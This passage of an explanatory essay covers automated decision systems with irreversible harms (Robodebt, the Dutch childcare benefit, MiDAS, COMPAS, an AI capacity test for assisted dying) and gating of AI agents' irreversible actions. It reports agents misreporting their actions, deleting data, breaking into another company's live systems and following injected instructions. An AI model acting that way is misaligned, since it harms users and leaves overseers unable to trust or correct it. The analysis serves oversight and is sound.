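State laws also miss many patients. According to KFF, most workers insured through their employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, writes that the same federal law gives patients notoriously limited remedies. A patient who wins in court can usually recover the cost of the treatment, but not compensation for harm she suffered by going without it. The federal government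 is also testing AI in advance approval for some services under traditional Medicare in six states. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

### Software that judges who may choose to die

Countries that allow assisted dying generally require the person to have mental capacity, which roughly means being able to understand and weigh the decision. Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor and campaigner, wants software, rather than psychiatrists, to assess this capacity. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) describes his plan for an avatar to interview the person. If the software found capacity, it would enable, for the next 24 hours, a device the person could use to end their life. Nobody has independently validated the software, and Nitschke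 hopes to run it alongside psychiatrists first.

Nitschke argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own views about suicide to the assessment. Gareth Owen, a psychiatrist at King's College London, gives this some support in *Capacity to end one's own life* (2024), which describes the field as "at the foothills" of knowing how to define this kind of capacity and assess it reliably. But without an agreed right answer, developers can train the software only to match the psychiatrists whom Nitschke distrusts. The software might give the same answer every time and still mistake an articulate person's despair for a settled choice. Owen also told British MPs that older people with terminal illnesses often have mental illnesses as well (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2025).

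If the software wrongly classifies someone as having capacity, a person who should have had help dies. Someone wrongly classified as lacking it suffers for longer but can usually ask for another assessment, unless they have only days left. Using the software to flag doubtful cases would therefore be much safer than using it to confirm that anyone has capacity. A psychiatrist who had already reached a view could see the flag and interview the person again.

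In January 2026, the House of Lords debated a broader ban, an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* that would have forbidden AI "to carry out any functions" under the proposed law. The health minister, Baroness Merron, replied that this could make the law unworkable because hospitals increasingly use AI throughout their systems. The Bishop of Hereford called the amendment "too blunt", according to Church in Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026). He wanted to keep AI that reads scans but leave the decision to people.

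Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, thought the bill already did this. He said in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026) that doctors who broke its rules could go to prison for up to five years, and that nobody can imprison a machine. But this shows only that a person must answer for the decision, since a doctor who signed whatever the software concluded could also go to prison. If Parliament wants doctors to do the assessing, it should write that into the law. The bill ran out of time in April, and MPs returned to a reintroduced version in September.

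### Three ways to create a false debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly between 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while claiming benefits, then found a job and earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden earnings while she was claiming. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$2,600 (13 × A$200), even though she owes nothing.

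Officials had previously used averaging less often and checked earnings with employers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt, often with old payslips because the scheme went back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond because of disability or distress. The markers placed on files to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

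In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it if something was wrong. Its officials read the law as all or nothing. A family that received €10,000 but couldn't prove it had paid a €500 share of the childcare fees had to repay all €10,000. Software helped choose whom to investigate, and for years it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined the cases. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

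Michigan's MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It also spread earnings over weeks in which people hadn't worked, much as Robodebt did. The system sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and if they didn't answer in time, it could find them guilty of fraud. Michigan then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest.

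| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly pursued | About 433,000 received false debts | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 | About 40,000, by the usual estimate |
| From warning or launch to a halt | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016; averaging alone ended in November 2019 | Ombudsman's report in August 2017; court changed course in October 2019 | Launched in October 2013; automatic findings ended in 2015 |
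| Repayment and compensation | Debts cancelled in 2020; further compensation agreed in 2025 | Government resigned in January 2021; payments continued for years | Settlement won final approval in 2024 |
| Beyond repair | Deaths by suicide, years of fear | Broken families, lost homes and childhoods | Bankruptcies, lost homes |

The Australian figure comes from *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report that puts the false debts at A$1.73 billion, or about A$4,000 each on average. The government pursued about 381,000 people for repayment, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. Dutch authorities also took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found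 no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely, although an average can't show what happened in any one family.

An official can cancel a debt notice in a minute, but that doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. By the time Robodebt's debts fell to zero, people had borrowed money, sold belongings or lived for years believing they owed the government thousands of dollars. The Royal Commission heard of a young man's suicide, and in a passage quoted by LSJ, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that people "were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". An agency filling in Canada's questionnaire could still have pointed to the right of appeal and answered "reversible", as the immigration department did for work permits.

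The agency would have done better to ask what a claimant was likely to do between receiving a false notice and getting it cancelled. She might use her rent money to pay the alleged debt. The agency could have prevented much of this harm by collecting nothing until an official had evidence of the debt beyond the averaged income, and by pausing collection whenever someone disputed the debt.

None of this damage required advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was dividing annual income by 26, and the worst of the Dutch debts came from a reading of the law that officials could have applied with a calculator. A bar limited to AI could miss such systems. The EU's AI Act, for instance, isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Modern AI might even have helped, since a model that read the student's payslips could have identified when she started work.

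### What judges may delegate

Judges have long had clerks research the law and draft opinions, and probation officers recommend sentences, but the limits on such delegation predate AI. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a federal judge with a crowded calendar sent two complicated antitrust cases to an experienced lawyer for trial. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was an "abdication of the judicial function". The parties were entitled to a judge and didn't have to show that the lawyer would decide badly. The same objection would apply to a machine, even one more accurate than a judge.

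Courts have allowed judges to consult software when sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider such scores alongside other factors, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to warn judges of the tool's limits. It is hard to tell whether a judge follows the rule on using scores, because a judge who has seen a high score can give other reasons for a long sentence.

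In parole decisions, a small mistake can be hard to correct. New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 despite a nearly spotless record in prison, after COMPAS rated him high risk. He compared his form with other prisoners' and worked out that someone had answered a question about him wrongly. The weights were secret, so he couldn't show how much the answer mattered, as the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described in 2017. The board released him that year, but he can't get back the extra months he spent in prison.

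Louisiana has gone further with a law, in force since August 2024, that bars prisoners from going before the parole board unless a computerised score rates their risk of reoffending as low. Richard Webster of Verite News reported in 2025 on a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his chance of a hearing because the score rated him a moderate risk. The score relied heavily on facts he couldn't change, such as his age when first arrested. The law requires people to follow the score in the cases where prisoners most need someone to question it.

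Recent guidance to judges is stricter. The American federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. England's guidance, revised in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text and administrative work, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also treat AI as an aid to judges, not a replacement.

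Even a judge who would never ask a chatbot to decide a case may unknowingly sign an order that contains its reasoning if she doesn't read her clerk's draft carefully. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that they had issued flawed orders drafted with AI. An intern had used it in one court and a law clerk in the other, and both orders went out before the usual checks.

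A legislature could also treat release and detention differently, as SB 1120 does with approvals and refusals. Kentucky lets court staff release some low-risk people accused of minor offences without waiting for a judge. The comparison is imperfect because a wrongly released defendant may hurt someone, while a wrong approval mainly costs an insurer money. But for minor charges, a night in jail is often the greater harm, and results from the model in the New York bail study suggest that careful prediction could spare many people from it.

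### Which systems the criteria would have caught

Suppose an official had graded each system before its launch by the harm that one mistaken decision seemed likely to do:

| System | Severe? | Irreversible? | Could the person in charge of the case change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's batch refusals | No, typically a few hundred dollars | No, patients could appeal | Yes, but hardly in 1.2 seconds |
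| Robodebt | Arguably | No, the agency could cancel the debt | Often nobody was in charge of the case |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Yes, debts of many thousands of euros | No | Officials and judges thought the law forbade it |
| MiDAS | Yes, a fraud finding and a fivefold debt | No | Only where a person reviewed the case |
| Louisiana's parole score | Yes | Yes, prisoners can't regain lost time | No |
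| Nitschke's capacity test | Yes | Yes | No |

A bar on decisions that are both severe and irreversible would have covered only the last two. A bar on decisions that are severe or irreversible would also have covered the Dutch system and MiDAS, and perhaps Robodebt. But officials already decided cases in the Dutch system, so requiring a human decision would have changed nothing there unless the officials could also have reduced the debt.

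A small trial would have revealed more than either wording. If Australian officials had checked 200 averaged debts against payslips before sending any letters, they would have found the fault within weeks. Michigan could have done the same with 200 fraud findings. The Dutch authority needed a different check because its officials were applying the rule as they understood it, so someone had to ask what would happen to a family with one missing receipt.

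Professionals did notice these faults, but often they had no power to stop the system. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned the head of her department about false debts. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised her employer that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Both governments carried on for more than two years after these warnings.

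Discretion in individual cases could not have fixed a rule that was wrong for thousands of people. A legislature could give such warnings more force by requiring an agency that loses an appeal over an automated rule to stop applying the rule to anyone, unless it takes the case to a higher court and wins.

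## Irreversible actions by AI agents

Michigan's fraud software and Louisiana's parole score each made one kind of decision, so an official could have graded the whole system before launch. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and a single task may take thousands of them. Suppose a company has an agent organise a conference, and the agent takes 4,000 actions in a week. Nearly all are harmless, like reading emails and rearranging the programme, but 20 are final or nearly so, such as paying a hotel, signing a caterer's contract or deleting an old mailing list.

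Designers usually apply the criterion to each action, because grading the agent as a whole is of little use here. Barring the agent because some of its actions are irreversible means people have to do the other 3,980 as well, while letting it run means nobody checks the 20 irreversible ones. If each of those 20 has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a company with 50 such agents should expect about ten permanent mistakes a week.

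### Sorting the actions

The company first lists the actions the agent can take with its tools and grades each one by how hard it would be to undo and how much harm a mistake would cause. It then puts a program, often called a gate, between the agent and its tools. The gate checks the details of each proposed action, because the same tool can make a payment of €40 or €40,000.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the order of the checks. The gate blocks anything on a list of prohibited actions, lets through anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody thought to list therefore waits for approval. For the conference agent, the result might look like this:

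| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the draft programme | Yes, from a saved copy | Small | Lets it through |
| Confirm a time with one speaker by email | No | Small | Lets it through, or asks |
| Cancel all 300 registrations | Yes, until people hear of it | Large | Asks a person |
| Pay the hotel €40,000 | Only if the hotel agrees | Large | Asks a person |
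| Give itself access to the payroll | Perhaps | Large | Refuses |

Nobody can unsend an email, so a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would constantly interrupt the agent over trivial messages. For messages that matter, a company can have the agent write a draft and a person send it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades drafts as fully reversible, and moving funds and filing reports with a regulator as irreversible.

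### Three versions from 2026

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. An agent may freely take actions that change nothing, and may take actions it can exactly reverse if it reports them afterwards. It needs approval or a budget agreed beforehand for actions it can only make up for at a known cost. It must ask every time if recovery would need a person or an outside process, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own. A change that anyone outside has seen can't be exactly reversed, so a public message counts as irreversible even if the agent deletes it a minute later.

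Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure reversibility by the cost of getting back to where the agent was, instead of sorting actions into classes. In their example, a shopping agent adds an item to a cart and then orders it. Every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing the addition to the cart costs 1. Undoing the order means getting the item back into the cart, which costs 3 if the shop hasn't shipped it (cancel, search, add) and 12 if it has (return, search, add).

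But the item may sell out while the agent is trying to add it again, and then it has to search again, perhaps many times. The cost is therefore 12 if things go well, and the worst case has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval unless the worst case stays within an acceptable budget. The worst case seems the right number to use, though their definition of undoing is strict. A customer who has changed her mind only wants her money back, which costs 1 or 10.

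*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores an AI agent's actions from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). The program uses a human-written table to look for a series of steps that would undo the action, and gives the series the score of its lowest-scoring step. If cancelling a booking incurs a fee, that step might score 0.7. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80, so the agent couldn't make the booking.

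All three groups tested their versions, but none measured whether fewer people suffered irreversible harm. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model and counted the actions their gate would have paused. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read. The gate would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to one action, while a simple rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have paused 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. In ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the finer sorting would not have saved people any work.

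Canonaco and colleagues analysed 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, without a live agent. They could guarantee a limit on the effort needed to reverse 383 of the actions and showed that 158 were irreversible, but their tests could not classify 813. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that can refuse an agent's actions, using six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the score for completed tasks in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, weaker models often scored higher with the gate, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A refusal that lowers the score may still have prevented harm.

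*Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether anyone could trace and repair it later.

### What developers and governments ask of agents

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes a principle headed "Control and communicate side effects". OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, users can now override this principle, which previously only OpenAI could do. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. A user can reasonably waive this protection for her own files, but not on behalf of 300 other people whose registrations the agent might delete.

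Another rule requires the model to treat side effects as real even when its task looks like a simulation or a test, unless the user explicitly instructs otherwise. Tests sometimes affect the outside world. In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) describes how about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system, from a pool the company was using for internal tests, broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that the company's own agents were responsible.

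The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to the usual proposal. It calls for special caution about destructive actions, on the grounds that pausing for human input is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published the same month, lists permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that may need approval. A company that follows the framework still has to decide which of its own agent's actions need approval.

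### Files that overwrote one another

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and tried to move the files there. Windows instead renamed each file to the missing folder's name, so each one overwrote the file before it. The agent then told Gupta that it had failed him.

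The loss was irreversible but not severe, because the files were experiments. A gate that graded actions by name might well have allowed the move, since moving a file is normally easy to reverse. To prevent the loss, the gate would have had to check that the folder existed or save a copy of the files first.

### Harmless steps that do harm together

Reading a customer list and emailing a supplier are each harmless, but an agent that does both may email the supplier the list. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore records what the agent has read. Once the agent has seen any data, the gate treats a message to an unapproved address as irreversible.

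Small costs can also add up. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring, a booking with a 10% cancellation fee might score 0.9 and pass. If the agent makes 100 such bookings of €100 each, they all pass because the score depends on the weakest step, not the total. Cancelling them all would cost €1,000. A limit on the total cost of undoing a task would catch this. Agents working together are harder to control, since one may be able to read the data and another to send it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore recommends testing the whole group.

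### More requests than anyone can read

In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, ordinary runs averaged about 1.6 approval requests each. A company whose agents carry out 2,000 such runs a day would get about 3,150 requests. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 13 people all day, and people who approve that many requests soon stop reading them.

One way to decide how many of an agent's actions to review is to compare the cost of a review with the harm it is expected to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model in which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, the agent should take 78% of its actions alone. If the harm is four fifths of the cost, that share falls to 8%, and if it exceeds the cost, a person should review every action. These percentages depend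 on assumed numbers, but they show how quickly the share of actions an agent should take alone can fall as the expected harm rises.

Sometimes a software attack will succeed before a competent person could review the response. The choice is then between letting the machine respond without approval and not automating the response at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Shutting off one server for an hour would be a good candidate for automation, since staff can turn it back on.

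### Agents and people who misjudge what is final

Agents don't always notice that an action is irreversible, so a company can't rely on asking them to stop first. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested five models on a puzzle in which an agent reads records and then travels back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read becomes fixed, so reading the wrong record can make the change impossible. Four of the models read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts.

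In the three newer models of those four, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and putting the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The time-travel scenario is artificial, but reading can be irreversible in ordinary work too, as when someone opens a sealed bid before the deadline. Zhang's result suggests that the warning should appear next to each risky action instead of once at the start.

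Agents also take steps in the wrong order. In an example from the *AgentAbstain* benchmark (2026), a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that a window seat is available before it cancels the original flight. Some agents in the benchmark took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused the task.

An AI agent can also wrongly report that an action is irreversible. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, it told the owner, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and got the data back.

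People who write the lists also disagree. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools in his own project with the help of an AI model, his grades matched the draft for only 75 and were stricter for 67. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count the chance that an outsider had noticed the change. Restoring a saved copy can also destroy work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, it erased a colleague's later edits whenever there were any.

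### Authority that people could not take back

So far, AI agents have acted under authority that people can withdraw. People could take a much larger irreversible step by giving AI systems authority that nobody could withdraw.

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about whether humanity should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees expect this to happen and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

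Amodei rejected Axios's implication that he favours surrendering human free will, calling it "absurd" in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are closer to each other than the argument suggests. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. Anthropic's constitution calls for extreme caution in granting AI irrevocable, high-stakes power, and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. Neither statement rules out people choosing to give AI such power later.

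Whether people could take authority back from an AI may matter more than how much it controls, which is the basis of Amodei's distinction. A driverless car can kill someone in a second, but a regulator can order the whole fleet off the road the next day. An AI system that ran the police and the elections might make mostly correctable decisions and still be impossible for people to remove.

Option value is a strong reason for people to keep the authority for now, since they could still hand it over in ten years. Waiting would do harm if the AI would have governed better, but people could get much of the benefit of better government by taking the AI's advice or lending it authority they can withdraw. However, more time may not settle whether to hand over the authority. An AI system that behaves well while people can switch it off gives only limited evidence of how it would behave once they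 couldn't, and they can't safely test that.

People might also lose the authority without deciding to give it up. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a small version of this in a bank. Each step in handling a loan may be safe to automate, but if software does all of them, the bank becomes less able to do the work manually, and going back gets harder. The paper's method, so far applied only to simplified job profiles, gives a warning when software does at least 80% of the work, measured by time, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in the process.

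That exception looks too generous, since a person who only signs the result may not know how to do the rest of the work. The bank could test this by having its staff handle loans without the software for a day, and a government could do the same with benefit claims. If the staff can't manage, the authority is already hard to take back, even if it is still legally theirs.
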